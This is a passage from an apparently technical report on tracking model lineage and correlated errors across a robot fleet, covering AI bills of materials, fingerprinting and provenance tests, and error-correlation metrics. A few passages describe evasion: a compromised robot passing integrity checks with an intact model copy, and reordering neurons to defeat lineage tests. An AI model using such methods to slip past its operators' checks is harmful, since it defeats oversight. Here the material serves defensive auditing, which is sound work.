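A compromised robot may also recognise the test images and answer them correctly, perhaps by keeping an intact copy of the model. Once an attacker has extracted the model, the correct answers are no longer secret. The operator can make the test images harder to recognise by changing them often and feeding them through the same path as live camera images.

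### Bills of materials for AI

An operator that buys a model or builds on somebody else's depends on the supplier for several fields of the manifest. The software industry already records such information in a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of a product's components. The two widely used formats are CycloneDX and SPDX, according to CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with 17 partner agencies.

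CycloneDX records a model's parent in a field called "ancestors". Its example for version 1.7 describes a text-to-speech model built on an older model that predicts speech sounds. The record lists the older model and its version under "ancestors" and links to the training data as a separate component. The field belongs to a section called "pedigree", which can also list variants whose exact relation to the model is unknown, as mix_sbom's *SBoM.CycloneDX.V17.Pedigree* explains. A supplier who knows only that two models are related can therefore still record the relationship.

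SPDX expresses parentage as a relationship between two entries. The types listed in SPDX's *RelationshipType* include "descendantOf", "ancestorOf", "hasVariant" and "trainedOn". "descendantOf" is a general term for any kind of component, so it does not show whether a supplier fine-tuned, imitated or compressed the parent. Naming a parent is optional, because the conformance rules in SPDX's *AI* profile require two statements about a model's licence and nothing about its origin. SPDX (2026) released a first candidate for version 3.1 for testing in January 2026. According to *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026), it updates the AI profile and raises the number of relationship types from 59 to 76.

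Official guidance began with a concept paper, *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from Germany's cybersecurity agency, BSI, and its G7 partners. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) followed in May with a voluntary list of minimum elements. The list covers much of the robot's manifest: the model's version and hash, its input preprocessing, its training, and the firmware and runtime it needs. It has no separate field for the parent, which appears under "lineage" in the general description of the model. The examples there are models used for fine-tuning or distillation (training a smaller model to imitate a larger one). Under a general rule, the list should also record when one component is "largely derived" from another, which could cover a compressed build.

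CISA's document of July 2026 applies to all software, including AI, but adds no elements specific to AI. It now calls for a hash of each component and a new bill of materials for each version. However, authors may leave out files that are not code, and a supplier could argue that a file of weights is not code. The document also defines a dependency as a component that another one needs in order to work. A fine-tuned model works without its parent, so authors need not list the parent. CISA now also requires authors to state whether missing information is unknown or withheld, a rule that operators could usefully copy into their own manifests. An operator who reads "Parent: unknown" can tell that two models may be related, but could easily read an empty field as "none".

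### The software number for vehicles

*UN Regulation No 156* (UN Economic Commission for Europe, 2021) legally requires carmakers to keep track of software versions. It came into force on 22 January 2021. According to the scope quoted in Glama's *UN Regulation No. 156*, it covers vehicles that permit software updates, including cars, lorries, trailers and tractors, but probably not pavement robots.

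The regulation uses an identifier called the RXSWIN ("RX software identification number") for the software configuration relevant to a vehicle's type approval, the official permission to sell that type of vehicle. UL, a certification company, gives the example of steering, which comes under UN Regulation 79. The number begins with "RX79" and continues with the manufacturer's identifier for a version of the steering software. According to itemis, a software company, the manufacturer must be able to show at any time which software versions an RXSWIN covers. If the vehicle does not store the number, UNECE requires the manufacturer to declare the software versions to the approval authority and make them easy to read through the vehicle's standard diagnostic port.

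An RXSWIN contains no information about a model's parent, and two vehicles that share a model can have different RXSWINs. UL advises manufacturers to use a different number for each software version in each vehicle type. A perception model that runs in both a van and a saloon car would then come under two numbers, and the manufacturer would have to look up the software behind both to find the common file. The requirements may also change. The documents in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 156* include questions from March 2026 about what an amended version of the regulation requires of the RXSWIN.

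| Record | Where a model's parent appears | Must the author name it? |
|---|---|---|
| CycloneDX 1.7 | "ancestors" field | No |
| SPDX 3.0.1 | "descendantOf" relationship | No |
| G7 minimum elements, May 2026 | "Lineage" in the model description | No, the guidance is voluntary |
| CISA minimum elements, July 2026 | No dedicated place | No |
| RXSWIN, UN Regulation 156 | Nowhere | No |

A bill of materials describes a product release, and an RXSWIN describes an approved configuration. The operator still needs a report from robot 0417 to find out what it has in memory.

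### Where inventories go wrong

At any moment some robots cannot report because they are in a basement, a workshop or an area without mobile coverage. The operator should count them as unknown rather than assume they have the latest version. Suppose a fleet has two variants, and in the past day 610 robots have confirmed variant A, 330 have confirmed variant B and 60 have sent nothing. Variant A then runs on between 61% and 67% of the fleet, and an operator worried about its spread should plan for 67%.

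The operator must also decide what an unverified robot may do. Oesch and colleagues warn that taking a healthy drone out of service, or interrupting a heart monitor, can do as much harm as an attack. Strict checks can also create a new common-cause failure. If every robot needs a fresh key each morning, an outage at the verifier stops all 1,000, and so does a release if nobody added its hash to the reference values. Keys that last three days would keep the robots running through a short outage, but would also let a stolen robot work for up to three days. Cutting off a stolen robot stops it from getting new keys and updates, but cannot recover weights that a thief has already copied.

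Robots can end up running different model versions even when nobody attacks the fleet. UL stresses that a device must be able to return to its previous state if an update fails, so after any large release a few robots are likely to be back on the old version. A workshop may also replace a robot's broken computer with one that has been on a shelf for a year. In both cases, the robot will appear up to date if the inventory records only which model the operator last sent.

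Differences between device classes are harder to notice because they can appear even when every robot has the intended build. The blog tianpan.co describes the problem on phones, from experience and without data. A team tests one compressed model on one good phone, and months later the owners of older phones complain about heat, battery drain or worse answers. An older chip that doesn't support low-precision arithmetic may pass the work to the phone's main processor, which can be five times slower. The file and its hash are the same on both phones, so the operator also needs to record where the model runs. The blog recommends attaching the model's hash to every logged event and comparing results by device class.

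An average for the whole fleet can hide a weak build. If the 8-bit build on 700 newer robots mislabels 1% of the test images and the 4-bit build on 300 older robots mislabels 4%, the fleet's average is 1.9%. An operator who accepts anything below 2% would approve the release, even though the older robots' error rate is four times that of the newer ones.

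## Recognising near-copies that carry different names

If the robot operator stores a model's weights in 8 bits instead of 32, converts them for another chip or runs one more step of training, the file gets a new hash and the inventory shows a new model, although the robots still label nearly every image as before. The new file is a near-copy, which differs from the original but keeps much of its behaviour. Even deliberately disguising a model may do little to change how it behaves. Zhang and colleagues point out that earlier techniques for altering a model by adding redundant parts left its outputs similar, so adversarial examples still transferred.

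The operator can use the manifest to look up the parent of any model it built itself. Bought models are harder to trace, because two suppliers may fine-tune the same public model and sell the results under their own names. Their documentation often doesn't reveal the shared parent. According to *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026), bills of materials for AI are not yet widely adopted, and *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites earlier work that found dependencies between language models were often implicit and poorly tracked. When the documentation doesn't help, the operator has to look for signs of common origin in the models themselves, which researchers call fingerprinting or provenance testing.

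### How common duplicates and relatives are

In an early count of duplicate models, Huang, Hu and Chen (2021, *Robustness of on-device Models*) searched 62,822 Android apps and extracted 267 models in TFLite, a Google format for models that run on phones. About 80% had exactly the same parameters as at least one other model, including 182 identical ones that used Google's Mobile Vision framework. They also attacked ten fine-tuned models. Attacks that used the public model behind each one succeeded more than three times as often as blind attacks, so an operator has good reason to know which models its own are related to.

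Almeida, Laskaridis and colleagues (2021), in *Smart at what cost?*, found 1,666 models in 16,653 of the most popular free Android apps, but only 318 distinct model files. They then set the duplicates aside, hashed each layer separately and found that 9% of the remaining models shared at least a fifth of their weights with another, and 4.2% differed from another in at most three layers. The 9% is probably too low, because a layer's hash matches only if the layer is unchanged, so fine-tuning that shifts every layer slightly would hide the relationship.

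These apps belong to many companies, so the counts are weak evidence about any one operator's fleet. Apps sometimes have diverse models by accident. *A First Look at On-device Models in iOS Apps* (2023) identified 1,883 models in 334 iPhone apps and found that the same app regularly uses different models on Android and iPhone.

Newer counts come from Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing models. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026) uses a July 2025 snapshot of the site, with about 1.86 million models and 3.02 million recorded links between parents and children. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) describes family trees there that vary widely in size. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that 7% of downloads go to models at least two rounds of derivation away from their origin.

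Wang, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Efficient LLM Storage Reduction via Tensor Deduplication and Delta Compression*, counted 5.69 million model files on the site, of which 1.18 million were exact duplicates that hashing can find. But at least 99.64% of the language models were fine-tuned versions of others, and hashing misses nearly all of these relationships. In a sample of 1,742 language models, removing identical files saved only 3.8% of the storage. Also compressing each model separately raised the saving to about 35%, and adding compression based on the similarities between related models raised it to 49.5%.

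### Comparing weights

To compare weights, the operator needs both files, and the two models must normally have the same architecture. Wang and colleagues line up the weights in order and calculate the bit distance, which is the average number of bits that differ per weight. Pairs from different families usually differ by more than 6 bits, while simulated fine-tuning gave distances of up to 6. With a threshold of 4, the test classified 93.5% of pairs correctly, but this figure does not separate false alarms from related pairs it missed.

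The threshold is 4 bits because Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, successive Meta models counted as separate families, are only about 4 bits apart. An operator looking for shared flaws might want to treat such a pair as related, so it should test borderline pairs a second way. The comparison fails between an 8-bit and a 16-bit build because their weights don't line up bit by bit, so the operator would have to compare the uncompressed originals.

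Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, devised a weight test with a known false-alarm rate. It relies on the order of neurons within a layer being arbitrary. Two networks that start from separate random weights will have similar neurons in the same places only by chance, but a fine-tuned model keeps its parent's order. The test measures how similar the two models' weights are, shuffles the neurons of one model 99 times, and measures again after each shuffle. If the models are unrelated, the original order has the same 1% chance as each shuffle of giving the best match. An operator that flags a pair only when the original order matches best will therefore wrongly flag 1% of unrelated pairs, whatever data the models learned from, provided that training treated all neurons alike.

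Zhu and colleagues tried this on all 210 pairs of 21 language models. All 69 related pairs got the lowest possible score, including pairs with a model made by training Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Raw similarity scores may be less dependable. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026), two weight-based scores dropped clearly for some fine-tuned versions of Llama 2. Zhu and colleagues suspect that comparing a model with its own shuffled copies puts such raw scores on a common scale.

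Reordering a model's neurons after fine-tuning defeats the test without changing any output. The reordering defence that Oesch and colleagues describe would therefore defeat the test on the operator's own robots. One possible solution is to compare invariants, which are quantities that reordering leaves unchanged, such as the products of certain weight matrices. However, Zhu and colleagues found other alterations that evade an earlier test of this type.

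### Comparing internal activations

Activations are the values that neurons produce while a model processes an input. The operator has to run both models on the same inputs and read these values, which in practice still requires the weights.

Zhu and colleagues built a second test that still works after someone reorders a model's neurons. Many language models have layers with two parallel sets of weights, called "gate" and "up", whose results the model multiplies neuron by neuron. As far as Zhu and colleagues can tell, reordering one set without reordering the other in the same way changes the model's outputs. The test pairs each neuron in one model with its closest match in the other, once by gate activations and once by up activations. The two pairings agree if the models are related, and otherwise agree only by chance.

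The false-alarm rate here is based on experiments rather than a proof. Scores for 141 unrelated pairs were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as expected for unrelated models, while every related pair scored practically zero. Zhu and colleagues also trained two models on the same data from different random starts. At four points in training, the pair scored 0.81, 0.44, 0.34 and 0.03. A threshold of 0.05 would have raised a false alarm at the last point, but because related pairs score so close to zero, the operator can lower the threshold to one in a million and still miss few of them.

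The activation test can also compare models with different architectures and locate the parts they share. Meta made Llama 3.2 3B by cutting down layers of Llama 3.1 8B, and the test identified which ones. Compression also seems to affect activations less. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, two activation-based scores stayed relatively high after the weights lost precision.

Neither of Zhu and colleagues' tests detects distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. The small model starts from its own random weights, so by their definition it is independent. It may still have learned the larger model's mistakes, so a negative result does not show that two models behave differently.

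*Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests its method on networks that are closer to a pavement robot's perception model, including classifiers. The method uses the difference between the weights of a parent model and its suspected child to build a third network that represents what fine-tuning changed. It then checks whether the suspected child and this third network together account for the parent's responses to chosen inputs. If the similarity score reaches a set threshold, the method places the two models in the same family. The method also needs the parent's weights from before the parent was trained, which a supplier may not have kept.

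### Comparing answers to chosen inputs

Some suppliers deliver a model as a locked module, so the operator can only send it inputs and compare its answers with those of other models. The comparison works across file formats, chips and architectures, as long as the models use the same labels.

Most models label an easy picture correctly, so agreement on it is weak evidence. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Queries, Representation & Detection*, therefore use only images that the reference model gets wrong, and check whether the suspect gives the same wrong label. An exact copy always does. Let α be the reference model's accuracy, α′ the suspect's, and δ the share of all images on which they disagree. A model that is not a copy then gives a different answer on such an image with probability at least

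(δ − (1 − α′)) / (1 − α).

If both models are 95% accurate and disagree on 8% of images, this is (0.08 − 0.05) / 0.05, or 60%. A randomly chosen image would separate them only 8% of the time.

On two existing benchmarks this simple test did about as well as the best published methods, and on a third set of images it did better. The comparison allowed each method a false-alarm rate of 5%. Setting the threshold for that rate requires unrelated models. With 19 of them, an operator can flag a suspect model that repeats more of the reference's errors than any of the 19 do. An unrelated suspect of the same sort will exceed them all one time in 20. The 19 should have the same task and similar training data as the suspect. Otherwise, two separately trained street models may appear related because both make errors on the same difficult streets.

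Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, give a full procedure for finding a language model's parent among several candidates:

1. The tester collects the candidate parents and some control models that are certainly not parents of the suspect.
2. It writes a set of random short prompts, avoiding any with an obvious next word.
3. It sends every prompt to every model and records the first token of each answer.
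4. For each candidate and control, it calculates μ, the share of prompts on which that model and the suspect give the same token.
5. If a control has the highest μ, the tester stops and names no parent.
6. If a candidate has the highest μ, a z-test compares that μ with each of the others. The z-test gives the probability that a gap of that size would arise by chance.
7. The tester names the candidate as the parent only if every comparison passes, with stricter limits to allow for the number of comparisons. The total risk of a chance result stays at or below 5%.

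Suppose the tester sends 1,000 prompts, and the best candidate matches the suspect on 62% of them, while the next-best matches it on 41%. The gap is more than nine standard errors, so chance is not a credible explanation. If the rates were 43% and 41%, the gap would be less than one standard error, and the tester would not name a parent.

Nikolić and colleagues tested the procedure on two collections totalling over 600 models. With 3,000 prompts, 90% to 95% of the parents it identified were correct, and it found 80% to 90% of the derived models. With more prompts, it found more relatives but also raised more false alarms. The 5% limit accounts only for chance in the choice of prompts. Independent models trained on similar text are similar to each other, and a test with enough prompts will detect that similarity.

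Poorly chosen controls reduce accuracy more. With only four randomly chosen controls, the share of correct verdicts fell to 55% in one collection and below 10% in the other, which had more specialised models. Nikolić and colleagues also assume that nobody has altered the suspect model to evade the test. Their results are for language models, so a robot operator that replaced the prompts with street images would have to measure the error rates again.

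*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) makes such a comparison using selected multiple-choice questions. The reference model answers each of these wrongly and confidently, whatever the order of the options, and few unrelated models give the same wrong answer. In one illustration, a related model matched the reference model's answers on 32 of 40 random questions, and an unrelated model matched them on 21. On 40 selected questions, the related model matched 39 answers and the unrelated model 10. Across 770 pairs of models, the method detected 87.8% of related models at a false-alarm rate of 1%. It too assumes that the supplier isn't trying to evade it.

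Even a 1% false-positive rate matters when there are many pairs of models to test. An operator with 20 models has 190 pairs. If 15 of those pairs are related, a test that finds about 13 of them would also wrongly flag about two of the other 175. The operator should confirm each flagged pair with a second method before acting on it.

### Grouping models into families

Huang and colleagues built a network of their 267 models, linking two models if their structure and parameters were both more than 80% similar. A program that looks for densely linked groups then found seven main clusters. Wang and colleagues save effort by reading the suppliers' documents first and calculating bit distances only where the documents are incomplete. They compare a model only with likely base models that have layers of the same shape. There are often fewer than five of these base models.

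The robot operator can do much the same. Suppose its 1,000 robots now run five products, each with an invented name and a different hash.

| Product | Robots | Evidence | Family |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaveSight 4 | 300 | Reference model for family A | A |
| PaveSight Lite | 200 | Manifest names the same parent as for PaveSight 4 | A |
| KerbView | 200 | Original weights 2 bits from those of PaveSight 4 | A |
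| StreetLabel | 200 | Reference model for family B | B |
| CityLens | 100 | Repeats 150 of 200 StreetLabel errors | B |

The operator can tell from the manifest whether the first pair are near-copies. KerbView comes from another supplier, which provides its uncompressed weights on request. These have the same layer shapes as PaveSight 4's weights, and the bit distance between the two sets is very small, so the two suppliers probably started from the same public model. Before relying on the bit distance, the operator checked its threshold on perception models of known origin, because Wang and colleagues set theirs for language models.

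CityLens is a locked module, so the operator sends it 200 images that StreetLabel gets wrong. CityLens repeats 150 of the errors, while 19 unrelated models each repeat between 35 and 70. The three products in family A each repeat between 40 and 62, so the operator has no reason to link them to CityLens or StreetLabel. If the operator counts by product name, no model runs on more than 30% of the robots, but the products in family A together run on 70%.

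When another product arrives, the operator can compare its model with one base model per family instead of with every product. *Fingerprints Run in the Family* (2026) proposes a registry of such base models for image generators. A model close to a registered base becomes a candidate descendant, and one far from every base starts a new branch. Distance to the base ranked a true family member ahead of an outsider in about 92% of comparisons. Determining which relative came first, perhaps to trace where a flaw entered, requires a different kind of test, since *Witness Overlap* (2026) treats detecting a family and ordering its members as separate problems.

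Membership in the same family is evidence that models share an origin, but the operator still has to measure whether they make the same errors. A missed link is therefore usually worse than a false one, since it can hide a flaw that most of the fleet shares, while a false link only leads to an unnecessary measurement.

Some models belong to two families. Developers can merge two models by combining their weights, and *Fingerprints Run in the Family* found that the merged models' fingerprints fell between those of their parents. If the operator put all linked models in one family, a single merged model on 20 robots would combine families A and B into one family covering the whole fleet. It is better to keep the families separate and count those 20 robots in both.

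## Measuring how often different models fail on the same inputs

To measure how often two models fail together, the operator runs both on the same labelled images and records which models get each image wrong. Shared ancestry does not reliably predict the result, because models with no common ancestor can make the same mistakes and closely related models can differ on the images that matter most. The failures are easy to count but harder to interpret, since two models may fail on the same image because they are alike or because the image is difficult. Researchers disagree about how to distinguish the two causes.

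### Measures for a pair of models

Suppose the operator tests models A and B on 1,000 street images. Each model mislabels 100 of them, including 40 that both mislabel.

| | B wrong | B right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| A right | 60 | 840 | 900 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The joint error rate is the share of inputs on which both models are wrong. If A and B failed independently, it would be the product of their error rates, 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, or 10 images. The actual rate is 4%, four times as high.

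The error correlation, ρ, puts this excess on a scale where 0 means independent errors and 1 means that the models always fail together. If p_A and p_B are the two error rates and p_AB is the joint error rate, then

ρ = (p_AB − p_A p_B) / √(p_A(1 − p_A) p_B(1 − p_B)).

For A and B this is (0.04 − 0.01) / 0.09, or 0.33. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, turn the formula round:

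p_AB = p_A p_B + ρ √(p_A(1 − p_A) p_B(1 − p_B)).

A lower correlation can come with more shared errors. Suppose the operator replaces B with model C, whose correlation with A is only 0.2 but which mislabels 20% of the images. The joint error rate is then 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.12 = 4.4%, slightly higher than with B. The joint rate can never exceed the error rate of the more accurate model, so making one variant very accurate keeps the joint rate low whatever the correlation.

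Another group of measures starts from how often two models agree and subtracts the agreement expected by chance. *Error consistency*, which *Beyond accuracy* (2020) introduced to compare image classifiers with people, counts two models as agreeing when both are right or both are wrong. With c_obs for the observed agreement and c_exp for the agreement expected from independent models,

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

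A and B agree on 88% of images, and independent models of the same accuracy would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. So κ is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.33, the same as the correlation, because the two models are equally accurate. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) shows that the results then look as if B's had been copied from A's on a third of the images and were independent on the rest. κ has to be low when one model is much more accurate than the other, so a low κ between two such models is poor evidence of diversity.

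Error consistency counts two wrong answers as agreement even if one model labels an image "bicycle" and the other labels it "kerb". *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), which counts agreement only when the answers are the same. CAPA can also use the probability that each model assigns to every possible answer. Suppose the robots' models choose among four labels, and A and B give the same wrong label on 30 of their 40 shared errors, so that they agree on 87% of images. Two independent models that spread their errors evenly over the three wrong labels would agree on 0.81 + 0.01/3, or 81.3%. CAPA uses the same formula as κ, which gives about 0.30 here.

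The best measure for the operator depends on what the robots do with the labels. If one robot brakes for a nonexistent kerb and another brakes for a nonexistent bicycle, both stop needlessly, so treating their errors as different would understate how often the models fail together. But if A labels a pedestrian as a bicycle and B labels the same pedestrian as a clear path, only B's robots drive on. The operator may do best to count only errors that lead to a wrong action, and to count needless stops and missed obstacles separately.

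For deliberate attacks the operator needs the transfer rate, which has a direction:

T(A→B) = (adversarial inputs built against A that also fool B) / (adversarial inputs built against A that fool A).

If 200 stickers fool A and 30 of them also fool B, the transfer rate T(A→B) is 15%. The rate might differ in the other direction. If 60 of 200 stickers that fool B also fool A, T(B→A) is 30%. The operator has to test both directions, since it can't choose which robot a thief will take. It should also leave out images that the second model mislabels without a sticker, or ordinary errors will inflate the rate. A low error correlation on ordinary photographs doesn't guarantee a low transfer rate, because an attacker searches for inputs that rarely occur in them.

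### Three or more models

For a fleet with three variants, pairwise figures don't show how many inputs all three get wrong. Suppose A, B and D each mislabel 100 of the 1,000 images, and each pair shares 40 errors. All three may mislabel the same 40 images, in which case the whole fleet fails on them. Or the three sets of shared errors may have no images in common, in which case at least one variant labels every image correctly. Every pair has a correlation of 0.33 in both cases.

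Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves the general result that pairwise correlations among three or more models don't determine how often all of them fail. When Chen gave 67 language models 330 mathematics problems, all 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted 2.3%. With only 17 such problems, the measured rate is uncertain, but its 95% confidence interval, 3.0% to 8.1%, is entirely above the prediction. An operator with several variants should therefore directly count the images on which all of them fail.

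### Evidence that separately built models share errors

Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) made the first large count of this kind for commercial systems in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*. They used an existing audit of commercial services for recognising facial emotions, spoken commands and the sentiment of texts, which covered three competing services for each task and eleven datasets in total. For each dataset they made a "failure matrix", a table with a row for every input, a column for every service and a 1 wherever a service was wrong. On one dataset of spoken commands, the three services had error rates of 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2%. If their errors had been independent, all three would have failed on 2.7% of the recordings, but they all failed on 12.9%. On all eleven datasets, the three services failed together more often than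 they would have if their errors were independent.

Toups and colleagues also followed the services from 2020 to 2022. When a service improved, inputs that both competitors had got wrong made up 27% of the errors it could have fixed, but on average only 10% of the errors it did fix. If an operator improves each variant separately, the joint error rate may likewise fall more slowly than the individual error rates.

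Most newer evidence comes from language models, which researchers have compared in much greater numbers than perception models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed answers from 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard, and ratings from 20 models of 1,800 pairings of a CV with a job. On Helm, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random errors.

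In these results, a 60% agreement rate means that when both models were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. It doesn't measure how often both were wrong, so it is not a joint error rate. Two models could give the same answer every time both are wrong, but both be wrong on only one question in 10,000.

More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers in all three of Kim and colleagues' datasets. Goel and colleagues found the same trend with CAPA. If the trend also holds for perception models, an operator that replaces its variants with more accurate ones will see fewer errors, but a larger share of the remaining errors may be common to all the new variants.

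Some reported correlations are high partly because of how the study defined an error. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast the answers to 568 yes-or-no questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. Spiro defined an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 or 0), and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would therefore have perfectly correlated errors, even if they had never influenced each other or learned from the same data. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, so the models probably have more in common than people do, but 0.77 is weak evidence of how much.

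### How much of the overlap is difficulty

Models can fail together simply because some images are hard for any model. Suppose 200 of the operator's 1,000 images show fog, heavy rain or a low sun. A and B each mislabel 40% of these hard images and 2.5% of the 800 easy ones, which again makes 80 + 20 = 100 errors each. If their errors are otherwise independent, we expect them to share 200 × 0.4² = 32 errors on the hard images and 800 × 0.025² = 0.5 on the easy ones, for a total of 32.5 instead of 10. A and B actually shared 40, which is only 7.5 more than difficulty explains. After allowing for difficulty, the correlation between their errors is 0.11 instead of 0.33.

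Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, build a general argument on this effect. Anyone who finds that models agree too much is comparing them with a null model, a description of how independent models would behave. Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues used null models that don't allow for the difficulty of individual questions. Jo and colleagues went back to answers from the same two leaderboards and used a null model from educational testing called item response theory. In its simplest form, the probability that model j answers question i correctly is

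P(correct) = Φ(a_i θ_j + d_i).

Here θ_j is model j's ability, d_i reflects how easy question i is, a_i is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ converts the sum to a probability between 0 and 1. A program estimates θ_j, d_i and a_i from the models' right and wrong answers. Once the null model included difficulty, most of the excess correlation disappeared, and some became slightly negative.

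A second experiment shows why that result may not mean the models are diverse. Jo and colleagues trained 57 models to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Forty were random forests, which combine many decision trees and tend to resemble one another. When the analysis included only the forests, they appeared uncorrelated, because the program treated the inputs they got wrong as difficult. Adding other types of model, some of which got those inputs right, revealed the correlation between the forests. Monoculture is therefore hardest to detect when nearly all the models in a population are similar.

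Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible null model can explain away any pattern of shared failure. They conclude that the analyst has to decide on theoretical grounds what the null model should be allowed to explain, and should then repeat the analysis with other reasonable choices. They find some monoculture among the Hugging Face models, because a more flexible analysis grouped those models by developer rather than by the subjects they were good at, but they can't tell whether there is any among the Helm models.

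The robot operator could easily make the same mistake as an analyst who looks only at random forests. If all its variants learned from images taken in dry weather, they will all fail on wet paving, and if the operator analyzes only those variants, it will classify wet paving as difficult. A model trained on winter images would get many wet-paving images right and reveal the gap in the variants' shared training data. The operator should therefore also test a few outside models, even if it would never install them on a robot.

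Difficulty can also be judged without using the models, for example by asking people. Two studies that did this reached different conclusions. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine language models on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, each of which 100 people had answered. A majority vote of the nine models was right 72% of the time, 22 percentage points less often than if they had been independent voters with the same error patterns. Difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed on a question, explained only 6.8% of this shortfall, or 13.5% with a finer grading.

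People did better at recognising what is difficult for image classifiers, which are closer to the robots' models. In *Trivial or impossible*, Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021) showed volunteers pairs of photographs from ImageNet, a standard test collection, and asked which one was easier for neural networks. The volunteers were right 81% of the time. At least ten of eleven very different classifiers were right on 46% of ImageNet's images, and at least ten were wrong on another 11.5%. In a separate experiment, the researchers changed one thing at a time about a single network, such as its architecture or the order of its training data, and error consistency stayed at about 0.7 whatever they changed.

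Removing the images that nearly every model got right or wrong reduced error consistency sharply, in many cases almost to zero. Part of that drop comes from the method, which discards the images on which the models agreed most. Even so, architecture evidently made a difference on images of medium difficulty, and the very easy and very hard images had hidden that difference.

*When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, 2026), a working paper, covers 395 language models and 27,842 questions. The median CAPA was 0.498, but the median correlation after adjusting for difficulty was −0.018. Only about 4% of the possible pairs of models had answered enough of the same questions to be counted. The adjustment also relies on difficulty estimated from the models themselves, so Jo and colleagues' warning applies. A new test of ten models on 1,500 new questions did find a small positive link between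 failures in models of different families. In a further experiment, giving the models severely conflicting instructions raised joint failure more than fourfold, so a rate measured in ordinary conditions may be far too low for a crisis.

If half of the robots run A and half run B, each of the 40 images can stop both halves, whether the image is difficult or the models share a weakness. An estimate of fleet-wide loss should therefore start from the raw joint error rate. The adjusted figure is useful for choosing a remedy. If fog explains nearly all the overlap, replacing B with another camera-based model of similar accuracy will probably change little, but a different sensor or a rule to wait at the kerb may help more. If a large excess remains after the adjustment, a differently trained variant is worth trying.

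### Why supplier names are a poor guide

Buying from two suppliers gives an operator little assurance that the models will fail on different inputs, so it doesn't replace this testing. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) explains that suppliers train on overlapping public data, start from the same base models and check their work with the same tests. It also cites an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues in which combining models improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent.

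In measurements on language models, pairs from different families or suppliers do tend to have somewhat less correlated errors, but the difference is small.

| Comparison | Same family or supplier | Different |
|---|---|---|
| Gorbett and colleagues, error correlation on true-or-false claims | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, share of false claims that both accept | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Chen, error correlation on a mix of easier tests | 0.53 | 0.46 |
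| Chen, error correlation on one hard test | 0.40 | 0.38 |

Gorbett and colleagues read the models' verdicts from their internal activations. The figures in the table come from one method of doing this. With another method, the cross-family pairs accepted slightly more false claims together (8.9% against 8.4%). Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so an operator gains far more by measuring the pair it intends to use than by just choosing models from two families.

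The effect of a shared supplier also varies between studies. Kim and colleagues found that, after allowing for accuracy and other features, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 7 percentage points more often on Hugging Face and 2 points more on Helm. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, found no significant effect. They asked seven language models to trade in 64 invented market situations, removed the part of each trade that responded to the gap between the price and the asset's true value, and correlated what was left. A pair's capability predicted its correlation well. But seven models make only 21 pairs, each model appears in six of them, and the study measured trades rather than errors. It is too small to overturn Kim and colleagues' result, though both studies found that capability matters.

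Models from different suppliers can also be near-copies. Two of the Helm models, one sold by Google and the other by a company called Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related. In Zinner's working paper, groups of models that failed together matched the developers' model families hardly better than chance.

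It may be possible to screen candidate language models with little effort before a full test. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected replies from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts. They estimated how much structure two models' replies shared by measuring how much better the replies compress together than apart. Pairs with less shared structure also shared fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated tests. The average correlation between structural difference and shared wrong answers was a modest −0.22 after controlling for meaning and capability. Groups of five models chosen for their structural differences gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable groups. The method needs long texts, so it would not work on a perception model that returns one label per image.

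### Choosing the test images

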